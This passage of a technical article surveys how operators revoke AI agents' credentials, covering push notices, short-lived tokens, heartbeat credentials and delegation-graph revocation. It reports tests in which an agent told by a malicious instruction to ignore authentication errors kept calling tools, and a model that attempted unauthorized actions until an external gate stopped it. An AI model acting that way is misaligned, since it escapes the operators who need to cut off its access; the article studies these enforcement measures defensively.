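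Polling can deliver events in place of push, but it can't by itself repair a failure behind the receiver. Liu and colleagues suggest having gateways confirm revocations and retrying when a confirmation is missing. Alternatively, the issuer can publish a log of revocations for gateways to read independently. The event could also stay pending until every gateway has confirmed it, but one broken gateway would then hold up the acknowledgment for all of them.

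### Accepted requests and completed revocations

The same gap can occur earlier, between the tool that requests a revocation and the issuer that carries it out. Parecki's draft Global Token Revocation describes a request to revoke all of a user's tokens. The issuer replies with code 204 once it has accepted the request and begun the revocation, but the draft states that this does not guarantee that every token is void when the reply arrives. If the user is unknown, the issuer returns a 404 error, which is more helpful than the success code that OAuth's older revocation standard specifies for an unknown token.

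As under that older standard, the issuer must revoke refresh tokens but need not revoke access tokens, so it may return 204 while an agent keeps using an unexpired access token. Once that token expires, the agent can't get a new one until the person whose tokens it uses logs in again.

Parecki adds an optional completion notice for callers who need to know when the work is done. Once the issuer has revoked all the tokens and enforced the new login, it acts as a transmitter and sends a "session revoked" event back to the tool that made the request. If no notice comes, the issuer may still be working, the stream may have failed, or the issuer may not support completion notices. The draft defines no field for an issuer to advertise that support, so the caller has to learn of it some other way. Liu and colleagues add that completion refers to the issuer's side. The notice doesn't require any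 gateway to confirm that it now refuses the tokens.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, now lists Parecki's draft as expired and archived, with no formal standing. The draft's distinction between acceptance and completion is still useful to any company designing its own revocation service.

### Notices compared with lookups

The number of notices depends on how often an issuer revokes something, while the number of lookups depends on how often agents make calls. Suppose a company has 200 gateways and revokes 20 credentials a day. Sending each notice directly to every gateway takes 4,000 messages a day. If each gateway instead looks up one token that is in constant use, and caches the issuer's answer for one second, the gateways make more than 17 million lookups a day.

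| | Push | Poll every 10 seconds | Lookup with a 1-second cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 4,000 | 1.7 million | 17.3 million |
| Usual delay in learning of a revocation | Time to send one message | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 1 second |
| Gateway loses its connection | It may not notice | Its poll fails | Its lookup fails |
| Gateway that nobody registered | It gets no notice and no error | It has no stream to poll | The issuer rejects its query |

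Push creates the most load at the worst time, when many agents must be revoked at once. If the company has to revoke 10,000 agents across 200 gateways, following the framework's recommendation of one event per message means sending 2 million notices. It could instead send each gateway a single event naming a group or a whole tenant, which takes 200 messages but also cuts off any harmless agents in that group or tenant.

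The bigger difference is in detecting network failures. When a lookup times out, the gateway can detect this and refuse the call. With push, a gateway receives no messages most of the time, so one that is cut off from the transmitter doesn't detect the problem and keeps accepting the agent's token. It could request a verification event every minute and refuse calls when none arrives. For 200 gateways, this would add 288,000 requests a day, still far fewer than lookups need, although a transmitter may limit how often receivers can make these requests.

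Push also depends on a complete list of receivers. If a team sets up a new gateway and nobody opens a stream for it, the transmitter sends it no notices and has no failed delivery to report. Services can use CAEP events to report new and active sessions, and an issuer could use these reports to learn where an agent is connected, but only for services that send these events.

Liu and colleagues compared ten designs in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, in which an operator blocked notices to some of the gateways. Asking the issuer at every request took 600 messages per gateway. Polling a signed log every 10 seconds took 6, and combining push with a readable log and repair by neighboring gateways took 8. With 20% of the gateways deprived of notices, the combined design let through an average of 0.9 calls per gateway after the revocation, compared with 50.5 for log polling. At 50%, it let through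 1.7 but needed 9.5 messages, more than the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance. Because they simulated the designs and did not test real products, the exact numbers matter less than the pattern that repair stops many more calls but needs more messages as more notices go missing.

### Notices in drafts for agent identity

Several proposed identity standards are specifically for agents, and some combine notices with a fallback check. All the proposals below are internet drafts, which are works in progress that anyone may submit to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it.

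*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) sets out three security tiers. In the lowest, gateways rely on a revocation list that a central registry must update within 15 minutes. An agent making 50 calls a second could make 45,000 calls in that time, and more if the gateway's own copy of the list is out of date. The middle tier, the default for sensitive operations, requires a check with the registry at every interaction. The highest tier adds checks on the connection itself. Singla calls it a misconfiguration to choose a tier for speed or availability without considering the threats. That is sensible advice, but companies with the most calls to check will be the most tempted to ignore it.

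According to Liu and colleagues, AIP provides for signed notices, retries after 1, 2 and 4 seconds, a "degraded" status for subscribers with problems, and a fallback to checking an agent's status. If the waits run one after another, the last attempt comes about 7 seconds after the first. A gateway that takes a minute to restart would miss every attempt and depend on the fallback. The April version of AIP was due to expire on 20 October 2026, and a newer one followed in June.

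Liu and colleagues also list the Agent Authorization Profile and the Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol, which cover delivering revocation events and invalidating the authority an agent has delegated. The versions they cite date from February and March 2026 and have passed their six-month expiry. The Delegation Receipt Protocol, another draft, makes a signed log of revocations the authoritative record and recommends monitoring it independently. Such a log would help when a receiver acknowledges a notice but fails to pass it on, since the transmitter then has no reason to retry.

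## Credentials that lapse unless they are renewed

Lookups, status lists and notices work only if information about a revocation reaches the enforcement point. An issuer can avoid this dependence by giving the agent a token that expires after a few minutes and has to be renewed. To revoke the agent, the issuer refuses the next renewal. Once the expiry time written in the token has passed, even a gateway that received no notice of the revocation rejects the agent.

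### How long the last token works

For plain expiry, the limit on the window is short:

window ≤ remaining lifetime + clock error

Suppose the repository agent's token expires at 12:03. After a revocation at noon, it still works for 3 minutes, or for 3 minutes and 10 seconds at a gateway whose clock is 10 seconds slow. Work that a service has already accepted can continue after the token expires. An administrator who wants to promise a limit on how long a token works after revocation has to allow for its full lifetime, since the issuer may have renewed it just before the revocation. If the issuer relies on a copy of its records that lags by 10 seconds, it may renew the token as late as 10 seconds after the revocation.

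*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes and notes that renewals slow the agent's work. Programs can avoid waiting by renewing early, but this makes revocation slower. SPIRE, a widely used system for issuing certificates to software, replaces a certificate once less than half its lifetime remains, according to SPIFFE's *Solving the bottom turtle*. An agent that renews at the halfway point always holds a credential with at least half its lifetime left, so a revocation at a random moment takes effect after three quarters of a lifetime, on average.

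For 1,000 agents that renew at the halfway point, the costs are:

| Lifetime | Renewals per hour | Time a revoked credential has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 24,000 | 2.5 to 5 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 240,000 | 15 to 30 seconds |

The number of renewals depends on how many agents there are, not on how often they call. One agent making 50 calls a second needs 180,000 uncached lookups an hour, but only 240 renewals if it renews a 30-second token every 15 seconds. A thousand agents that each call once every 20 seconds need 240,000 renewals an hour, but only 90,000 lookups if each result is cached for 30 seconds.

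Even with a credential that expires after five minutes, an agent making 50 calls a second could make 15,000 calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore proposes limiting the number of operations a credential allows. A limit of 200 would stop that agent after four seconds, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. The gateways would need to share a count, though, because four gateways counting separately would allow 800 operations.

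Certificate lifetimes are much longer on the public web. Ristić's *Bulletproof TLS Guide* describes website certificates that last up to seven days and carry no revocation information. In seven days, an agent making 50 calls a second could make about 30 million calls.

Refusing renewal also lets an administrator pause an agent without deleting it. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining a permanent identity record with short-lived, narrow authority. They give the record four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. While the record is suspended, the issuer can refuse renewals and keep the agent's history for an investigation.

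### Refresh tokens and open connections

A short-lived access token often comes with a refresh token that lasts much longer. Airlock's *Security best practices for OAuth 2.0 and OIDC*, a vendor's guide, recommends less than an hour for access tokens but says the lifetime of refresh tokens depends on the use case. An agent with a five-minute access token and a six-month refresh token can keep renewing its access for six months unless the issuer refuses the refresh token. If the issuer doesn't check the company directory before each renewal, an agent that an administrator has removed from the directory still gets a new access token every five minutes.

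The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) adds fields in which the issuer can state when a refresh token and the user's authorization will expire. These fields let the client see a long lifetime but don't shorten it.

Another safeguard is rotation, in which the issuer replaces the refresh token at every use. If someone later presents an old token, two copies are probably in circulation. Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* describes an issuer that rotates tokens by default and, if the administrator has turned on a second setting, can respond to the reuse of an old one by revoking every token descended from the same grant. Rotation can reveal that a token was stolen, but it doesn't stop a misbehaving agent, because the agent always holds the newest token.

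Some protocols for communication between agents don't enforce short lifetimes. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found one whose guidelines recommend short-lived tokens but leave enforcement optional.

An open connection, like the noon agent's to its database, can also outlast the credential that opened it. Agent Harbor's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Deployment Guide* explains that new connections use the latest certificate, while existing ones continue until someone closes them. A service can close connections when they reach a maximum age, but that time is added to however long the agent held the certificate before connecting. With one-hour certificates and an eight-hour limit on connections, an agent that connects in its certificate's last minute can keep access until almost nine hours after the certificate was issued.

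### Short certificates for running programs

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to running programs, called workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A company can register an AI agent as a workload. A helper program on the agent's machine then fetches a certificate from the SPIRE server and keeps replacing it.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for signed tokens. To revoke an agent, an administrator deletes its registration, and the server stops issuing certificates for it. Under the SPIFFE standard, the client "should" then stop using its old certificate, but a client that doesn't can keep presenting it until it expires, 30 to 60 minutes later. An administrator can also set an expiry date on the registration, but SPIFFE warns that this feature is for managing data, not for security.

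The standard allows the server to distribute revocation lists as well, but does not require it. Teleport's *Workload Identity Revocations* describes a commercial issuer that adds explicit revocation, and it warns that services checking certificates may cache revocations.

SPIRE's operators could shorten the window by issuing certificates with shorter lifetimes, but a server outage would then stop healthy programs sooner. SPIFFE advises that no single lifetime suits every deployment. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting for how long an outage programs should be able to survive. The minimum is 24 hours, and certificates must last at least 12 hours longer than the chosen value to guarantee that programs survive. An operator who uses this setting therefore needs certificates that last at least 36 hours, and a revoked agent could keep using one for at least a day.

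SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the one-hour lifetime and runs two independent servers, either of which can renew a certificate. The servers share no data, so an administrator has to delete a revoked agent's registration from both, or the server that still has it will keep renewing the agent's certificate. The guide also calls short-lived credentials "unforgiving about clock skew". A server whose clock is a day off issues certificates that every other machine rejects, and the error messages don't mention the clock.

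### A heartbeat from the parent agent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to shorten the window to seconds without issuing a new credential to every agent. Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 helpers, each with a one-hour token. The operator sees the assistant introducing security flaws and shuts it down, but the helpers keep changing code until their tokens expire.

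Under the proposal, a helper's credential works only with a recent heartbeat, a message signed by its parent. When the parent creates a helper, it derives a private key for the helper and issues a credential. The credential contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, that ties the helper to the parent's heartbeat key. Each enforcement point stores the parent's public heartbeat key in advance.

The parent divides time into numbered intervals. In each interval it signs the current number with its private heartbeat key and sends the result, 168 bytes long, to its children. When a child makes a call, the enforcement point sends it a random challenge, and the child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat. The enforcement point then checks that:

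- the heartbeat is recent enough by its own clock;
- the parent's signature on the heartbeat is genuine;
- the fingerprint in the credential matches this parent and child;
- the child's signature is genuine.

The gateway makes these checks without contacting the issuer or the parent. To revoke all the children, the operator stops the parent, and the heartbeats the children hold go stale. Because each child brings the proof with it, a gateway that has lost contact with the issuer can still tell a revoked agent from one that hasn't been revoked. If the gateway had to look up each agent's status with the issuer, it would have to accept both or refuse both.

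A parent can also drop a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But in the published algorithm, all the children receive the same heartbeat, so a dropped child that gets a copy from a sibling would pass every check.

Deochake proves this limit on the time a child can keep authenticating after its parent stops:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

W_z is that time, which Deochake calls the zombie window. W_max is the maximum heartbeat age the enforcement point accepts, and Δ_h is the length of an interval. The sum includes Δ_h because the enforcement point measures age in whole intervals, so a heartbeat signed at the start of an interval counts as new until the interval ends. ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the enforcement point's.

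In an invented example, the parent sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, gateways accept heartbeats up to 60 seconds old, and clocks differ by at most 2 seconds. The parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and then stops. The gateway counts age in whole 30-second intervals, rounded down, so it accepts the heartbeat until 12:01:30, when the heartbeat is three intervals old. If the gateway's clock is 2 seconds slow, this happens at 12:01:32. The window is 60 + 30 + 2 = 92 seconds.

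Deochake recommends a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30, so children can continue for up to 40 seconds after the parent stops signing, or 41 with a clock error of one second. If the parent's process keeps running after the command to stop, its heartbeats continue and so do its children. Zhu and Wang point out that heartbeats and short lifetimes do not by themselves end other tokens or persistent jobs that the agent has already created.

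### What the tests measured

Deochake implemented the scheme in two programming languages and tested it on one Apple workstation. The longest measured window was 39.2 seconds with 10-second intervals, where the limit was 40 seconds, and 7.8 seconds with 2-second intervals, where the limit was 8 seconds. In a test with three levels of agents, the lowest was refused after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. Deochake counts that test as passed and does not explain the difference.

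The headline result is a window 90 times smaller than with OAuth. That figure is 3,600 seconds divided by 40, which compares heartbeats with a one-hour token that no gateway ever checks with the issuer. The window is 7.5 times smaller than with the five-minute certificates in the same comparison. It may be no smaller than with a gateway that checks tokens with the issuer and caches the answer for 30 seconds, as long as the issuer is reachable.

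A token with a 40-second lifetime would give about the same window but make more work for the issuer. If 10,000 agents each renewed their tokens halfway through that lifetime, the issuer would have to sign 500 tokens a second, which is SPIRE's default limit for requests from one network address. A parent signs one heartbeat every 10 seconds, however many children it has, although it has to deliver a copy to each.

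The cryptography is fast. Creating a heartbeat, creating a child's proof and checking both took 0.26 milliseconds on average in the faster implementation. That excludes the time to send the challenge and reply over a network.

Deochake tested working agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on software tasks such as reviewing files and querying a database. Five tasks took 19,700 milliseconds in total with heartbeats and 19,561 without, an overhead of 0.71%. The model took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds to respond to each call, so ordinary variation could easily exceed the 139-millisecond difference. The measured delay of about 6.5 milliseconds per tool call is better evidence that the overhead is small.

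In another test, five agents kept working after Deochake killed their parent agent. With OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The paper's abstract reports zero tool calls after revocation in a related test, but that count covers only calls made after the window had closed.

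In a related test, an agent had received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It made 20 calls when the only safeguards were inside its own software. With heartbeats, all 10 of its attempts failed. Any gateway that had received notice of the revocation would also have refused those calls, so the result is stronger evidence for enforcement outside the agent than for heartbeats in particular.

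The largest test of revocation through several levels used 49 agents: one root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds; the limit was 20. The lowest level lost access no later than the level just below the root, which suggests that the enforcement points checked the whole chain of parents. The published algorithm, however, checks only the immediate parent. A gateway that followed it exactly would accept a sub-worker for as long as the worker above it sent heartbeats, even if the root had stopped.

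### What the limit assumes about clocks and keys

A slow clock at the enforcement point makes old heartbeats look fresh. When Deochake set the clock back by 30 seconds, the window grew from 40 seconds to 70. A fast clock makes the enforcement point refuse healthy agents too soon. An ordinary computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day if uncorrected, so it would take more than two weeks to drift 30 seconds. Synchronization over the network normally keeps the error below a tenth of a second, but an attacker who can forge the time signal could set a gateway's clock back.

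The parent's heartbeat key also has to stay secret. Anyone who copies it can sign heartbeats until every enforcement point is told to stop trusting the key, which again requires a notice over the network. Deochake therefore assumes that the key sits in a secure enclave, hardware that uses a key without revealing it. The design derives the heartbeat key from the parent's identity key, so the hardware has to protect both. An attacker who controls the parent's software might still be able to get signatures from the enclave until someone shuts the parent down.

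Most agents are far from meeting this assumption. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes their usual credentials as broad secrets that anyone can copy and use, protected by controls that the agent "can be talked out of". *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts the heartbeat limit only under the scheme's "timing and key assumptions".

Introducing heartbeats gradually is risky because gateways that haven't been updated check only a token's ordinary expiry time. When Deochake adds heartbeats to OAuth tokens, the tokens get a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat is supposed to end access much sooner. If a gateway that hasn't been updated previously received one-hour tokens, it could now accept a revoked token for up to 24 hours instead of one.

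### When healthy agents lose their parent

A gateway cannot distinguish a parent that an operator has stopped from one that has crashed or lost its network connection. With the recommended settings, healthy children lose access about 40 seconds after heartbeats stop arriving. Deochake concedes that this is unacceptable for critical work.

Occasional lost heartbeats do little harm. In a simulation with 100 children that randomly dropped a tenth of all heartbeats, gateways refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. But a broken connection loses every message at once, and this simulation is of little use for predicting the effects. In another simulation, each agent passed heartbeats on to three randomly chosen peers. About 11 of the 100 agents were never connected to the rest, so they permanently lost access even though the parent was healthy.

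Deochake replies that an agent able to cause irreversible harm should stop when nobody can confirm that it still has permission. This argument, like the general case for failing closed, is stronger for an agent that makes payments than for one that watches for equipment failures. Losing contact with the parent may also mean that nobody is supervising the agent. The operator can set a different maximum age for each kind of task.

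Sending heartbeats over two separate routes reduces false refusals without lengthening the window, whereas a grace period adds one interval to the window for each extra interval allowed. The parent can also sign future heartbeats in advance and give them to its children. With three in reserve, the refusals in the first simulation fell from 0.15% to 0.01%, but at 10-second intervals the children could keep working for 30 seconds longer after a revocation, or 70 seconds in all. Deochake argues that this doesn't weaken safety because an operator can replace the parent's heartbeat key, which invalidates the reserved heartbeats. However, the new key must first reach every gateway, and a gateway that is cut off will accept the reserved heartbeats until they run out.

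## Revocation when agents have delegated to other agents

When a parent agent's heartbeats stop, every agent below it loses access. This is correct only if all their authority came from that parent, but agents often share helpers, which may hold authority from several sources.

In the noon example, the maintenance agent started a documentation agent at 10:00. Suppose that at 10:30 a release agent, run by another team in the company, also authorized the documentation agent to write release notes. At 11:30 the documentation agent passed some of its work to a translation agent. If every grant covers the same permission, to write to the repository's documentation folder, the delegation graph looks like this:

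```
company --> maintenance agent --> documentation agent --> translation agent
company --> release agent ------> documentation agent
```

Each arrow is a grant. An agent may write to the folder if at least one path of grants leads from the company to that agent. At noon the administrator revokes the company's grant to the maintenance agent.

### Removing too little or too much

Suppose first that the release agent never made its grant. The issuer voids the maintenance agent's credential, and the gateways refuse that agent's calls. But the documentation agent has its own credential, so it keeps writing, and so does the translation agent, even though the company has withdrawn the original authority that both are using.

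The administrator could tell the issuer to void every credential below the maintenance agent as well. This may still miss the translation agent if an outside contractor runs it and the contractor's issuer granted its credential, because the company's issuer has records only as far as the documentation agent. *VERA* calls this under-revocation and notes that OAuth, SPIFFE and Kubernetes (a common system for running software on many machines) each revoke only within one administrative domain.

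With the release agent's grant in place, the same cascade revokes too much. The issuer voids the documentation agent's credential because it sits below the maintenance agent. The translation agent stops too, and the release team's notes stay unfinished even though nobody withdrew that team's authority. Zhu and Wang point out that a cascade can cut off shared agents like this and still miss a message that a sub-agent has already queued.

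The administrator pressed the same button in both cases, and the results differed only because of the release agent's grant. An issuer therefore can't tell how far a revocation should cascade without checking the other grants.

### Choosing what a revocation should do

Database designers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because database users could also pass on their permissions. In *Revocations*, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001) classified ways of revoking permissions along three dimensions: propagation, dominance and resilience. Each has two options, which gives eight kinds of revocation. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014) wrote these out as step-by-step procedures.

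Propagation is whether a revocation also affects agents further down the delegation chain. In a global revocation, the issuer deletes the company's grant to the maintenance agent, then deletes every grant made by an agent that has just lost its right to delegate, and repeats this until no such grants remain. The documentation and translation agents both lose access unless the documentation agent also has a grant from the release agent. In that case, the documentation agent keeps its right to delegate, so the deletions stop there and both agents keep their access.

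A local revocation is meant to remove only the maintenance agent's access. The issuer still has to delete the maintenance agent's grant to the documentation agent, because the maintenance agent no longer has any authority, but the issuer replaces that grant with an equivalent one directly from the company. Cramer and colleagues recommend this for an employee who moves to another job, and it would suit an agent that the company retires in a routine upgrade. It is a bad choice after a compromise, because the company would be directly authorizing a helper that the compromised agent had picked.

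Dominance concerns whether a revocation also removes other agents' grants to the same agent. Suppose the maintenance agent has also started a testing agent, which has given the documentation agent a further grant. If the maintenance agent weakly revokes its own grant to the documentation agent, the testing agent's grant survives. A strong revocation deletes the testing agent's grant too, because all of the testing agent's authority came from the maintenance agent. The release agent's grant survives both, because the release agent got its authority from the company by a separate path. A strong revocation by the company would delete the release agent's grant as well, because every grant in the graph ultimately depends on the company.

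A resilient revocation also blocks later grants. If the issuer only deletes the maintenance agent's access, the release agent could give it new access at 12:05, perhaps to get help finishing a task. To prevent this, the issuer can record a negative authorization, an entry that blocks access until someone removes it. A strong negative authorization from the company would block the release agent's new grant, but a weak one would not, because it affects only the company's own grants. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini, 2017) therefore treats a weak, resilient revocation as a contradiction. A negative authorization leaves the old grants on record, so an administrator can also use one to pause an agent and later restore the graph as it was.

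Cramer and Casini also found that the outcome of some of the 2001 procedures depends on timing. In one of their examples, a user has granted a right to B and C, and makes a strong global revocation against B just as B is about to pass the same right to C. C keeps its access if the revocation comes first but loses it if B's grant comes first, even though C also had a grant from the original user. Agents can create grants in a fraction of a second, so such races could be common. A misbehaving agent could also make needless grants to other agents just before its own revocation, causing them to lose access too.

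Negative authorizations are hard to handle when several interact. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, compares three published definitions of their effect. Under two of them, an agent could get access even when every path to it from the resource's owner contained someone who had blocked it. The third prevents this, but deciding whether an agent has access becomes NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large graph. The problem becomes manageable if a company limits the length of delegation chains or arranges its principals in a strict tree. A length limit is probably the easier rule for agents, since a helper shared by several agents doesn't fit neatly into a tree.

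### VERA's exact answer

*VERA* addresses a narrower question: if someone withdraws one grant, and any one remaining path is enough for an agent to keep its authority, which agents should lose theirs? The rule is:

lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the delegation graph, e is the revoked grant, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the company by some path. The backslash means "except". A program lists the agents in reach(G), deletes the revoked grant, lists the reachable agents again, and keeps those that appear only in the first list. These are exactly the agents for which every path from the company used the revoked grant.

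In the noon example, the program reaches all four agents before the revocation. Afterwards it reaches all but the maintenance agent, so only that agent loses authority. If the release agent had never made its grant, the program would reach only the release agent after the revocation, and the other three would lose authority.

When two revocations happen at the same time, an agent can keep access it should have lost. Suppose the release team withdraws its grant to the documentation agent just as the company revokes the maintenance agent. One server checks the release team's revocation and finds that the documentation agent still has a path through the maintenance agent. Another server checks the company's revocation and finds a path through the release agent. Each result is correct for its own revocation, but if the issuer merely combines them, the documentation agent keeps working without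 a valid path. The issuer has to delete both grants before computing the result, or process the revocations one at a time and update the graph in between.

The researchers tested this shortcut on nearly 40,000 sets of grants in random graphs, and combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They chose grants that led to shared agents, so the error would be rarer among ordinary revocations. But an administrator responding to an incident is quite likely to revoke several related grants together.

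### Checking the answer across organizations

A contractor's gateway has no reason to trust a list of revoked agents that the company computed by itself. *VERA* therefore requires each grantor's organization to sign the grant. When someone revokes a grant, the gateway receives a list of agents that keep their authority and a list of those that lose it, with evidence for both.

To prove that an agent keeps its authority, the sender shows one path of signed, unrevoked grants. Proving that an agent has no such path is harder, because a dishonest sender could leave out a surviving grant. The organization that runs each agent therefore signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted, and the gateway checks that every unrevoked grant on the list comes from another agent that is also losing its authority. A signed roster of all the agents prevents the sender from omitting an agent from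 both the list of those keeping authority and the list of those losing it.

In tests, the prototype rejected all 40 attempts to cut off a working agent by hiding one of its grants. It also detects when someone has replaced a revocation log with an older version, provided the gateway has already seen a newer one. These checks assume that no organization signs contradictory evidence.

For a graph of 2,000 agents, the prototype took about 2 milliseconds to find the agents that lose authority and 464 milliseconds to verify the evidence. A gateway does this once per revocation and stores the result, so individual calls have no comparable delay.

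The main evaluation used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, but the repeats were deterministic, so the useful sample is 25. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had several grantors. On average, a full cascade removed too much for 47% of the grants, and a cascade confined to one organization's records removed too little for 62%. Because the workflows were few and designed by the researchers, these percentages are weak evidence of how often companies meet either problem.

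In a test of 320 revocations selected because they affected an agent with a second grantor, *VERA* preserved the shared agent every time and a full cascade never did. Both results follow from the definitions, so the test checks the software but isn't evidence that the rule is a good one.

The best evidence that shared agents are common comes from 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 LangGraph applications built by other developers. Of these graphs, 31 contained a component with more than one parent. But an arrow in these graphs shows only that one component can run after another, and the first may not have granted the second any authority. Most of the graphs also contained loops, which *VERA* can handle only after someone separates the repeated runs.

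The rule also has to match the company's policy. If the documentation agent needs approval from both teams, losing either grant should stop it, but *VERA*'s formula would let it continue. A surviving grant also doesn't show that an agent is safe. If an attacker controlled the maintenance agent, that agent may have given the documentation agent malicious instructions, and the release agent's grant doesn't remove them. The administrator should then suspend the documentation agent itself, even though this interrupts the release team. *VERA* allows for revoking a whole agent in some cases, such as when a key is stolen. It relies on other systems to deliver revocations.

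### Why a table of current access is not enough

To compute the right answer, the issuer needs to know which grants are in place. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a table of who can currently reach whom is not sufficient.

Without the release agent, two different histories can produce the same table. In the first, the company authorized the maintenance agent, which authorized the documentation agent. In the second, the company also authorized the documentation agent directly. In both cases, the table shows that the company can reach both agents and that the maintenance agent can reach the documentation agent. But when the company revokes the maintenance agent, the documentation agent should lose access in the first history and keep it in the second. An issuer that has kept only the table cannot determine which outcome is correct.

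The proof extends this to longer chains. In a line of N agents, the company authorizes the first and each agent authorizes the next. A shortcut is a grant from the company or an agent that skips over at least one agent in the line. Adding one leaves the table unchanged, because the line already connects its two ends. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and each can be present or absent, so 2^(N(N − 1)/2) different graphs share one table. One could test for a particular shortcut by revoking every other grant to the agent it would authorize. That agent would keep its access only if the shortcut existed.

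With 10 agents there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion graphs with the same table. Storing the missing information takes only one bit per shortcut, which is 45 bits for 10 agents and about 62 kilobytes for 1,000. An issuer must keep every distinction that could affect a later decision, but it doesn't need a full history of past events. A developer might discard the grant records because the table seems to contain everything a gateway needs today.

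The issuer also needs a rule for what happens to an agent's grants when that agent loses its authority. Suppose the company restores the maintenance agent at 13:00 after an investigation. If the issuer kept that agent's old grant on file, the documentation agent regains its access too, although nobody decided that it should. If the issuer deleted the grant at noon, the maintenance agent has to make it again. Choi and colleagues prove their result for both rules. Deletion is safer after an incident because someone can then review each helper before it regains access.

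### Leaving the records to a language model

Some agent systems let the model keep track of who has authorized what. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented episodes. Both episodes in a pair had the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but their earlier grants differed, so the right decision was "allow" in one and "deny" in the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it decided both episodes correctly.

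Four open-weight models received a summary of events limited to 256 tokens. Three solved none of the 16 pairs and the fourth solved two. When the researchers also supplied the correct decision from a trusted source, each model solved 15 or 16. This shows only that the models could follow a supplied answer. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with only a summary. No model could have done better with those summaries, because the two summaries in each pair were identical.

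In a harder test, models had to maintain the records themselves. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 read events in batches and rewrote a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each batch. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 61. Given an exact record of the grants instead, Qwen solved 94 and Gemma solved 88. The exact record always fitted within the token limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the errors. Some memories had lost a grant that another grant depended on. In other cases, the memory was good enough but the model still answered incorrectly.

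The researchers also ran Qwen on two sets of 128 episodes, and in each set it attempted eight unauthorized actions. When the system carried out whatever the model proposed, all eight took effect. When a gate outside the model checked each proposal against a trusted record, none did. The episodes were artificial and the researchers tested few models, so the error rates may differ in other systems. The gate is a sound design even for a much better model because it relies on the trusted record rather than the model's memory. That record must be up to date, and the researchers did not test what happens when it is stale.

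### When an old copy comes back

The graph so far treats each agent as fixed, but operators replace agents, run several copies and restore earlier versions. Some agents also rewrite their own code. Each of these changes can bring back revoked authority.

Suppose the company replaced version 7 of the maintenance agent with version 8 at 11:45, and the administrator revokes version 8 at noon. At 12:30 a technician restores version 7 from a backup to get the service running. The backup may contain version 7's old token, which nobody revoked. Or the issuer may recognize agents by a digital fingerprint of their files, and the restored copy would match a version the company once approved.

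*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* proposes separating an agent's code from its authority. A central ledger gives each newly authorized launch a new generation number, even if its files are identical to those of an earlier launch. A restored copy of version 7, for example, might become generation 9. It can't use generation 7's approval or recover budget that earlier generations have spent. In one test, a generation had used 90 units of a 100-unit budget, and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

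Replacement has to happen in one step. If the ledger activated the new generation before retiring the old one, a crash in between would leave both with authority. The proposed ledger makes both changes in a single transaction, so after a crash it recovers either the state before the replacement or the state after it.

If an agent may spend 100 units and each of two copies inherits that permission, the copies can spend 200 units in total. The ledger prevents this by dividing the original's remaining allowance between the copies and retiring the original.

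Each generation's record lists a unique mark for that generation and for each of its ancestors, so that revoking one generation also revokes every later version descended from it. When an administrator revokes an ancestor, the ledger adds that ancestor's mark to a permanent list. The enforcement point refuses new actions by any generation whose record contains a listed mark, so a copy that was offline during the revocation gets no further authority when it reconnects. If the technician still wants to run version 7 after the noon revocation, someone outside the revoked lineage has to issue a new grant.

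The ledger also guards against replayed requests. Each request for an action with a lasting effect has its own identifier. If an agent sends the same request twice, the ledger returns the original receipt without spending the budget again. If the agent reuses the identifier for a different request, the ledger rejects it. A restored agent that repeats its last payment request with the same identifier would get the old receipt, but if it generates a new identifier, the ledger would treat the payment as a new request.

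In the evaluation, the prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 cases, allowing 14 and refusing 18. A simplified model that only cascades revocation along delegations got 23 right, missing cases such as rollbacks and overlapping replacements. The researchers wrote both the cases and the simplified models, so the scores show that their software follows their rules and that a cascade alone leaves gaps. In 16 forced crashes during a replacement, the prototype always left exactly one generation active.

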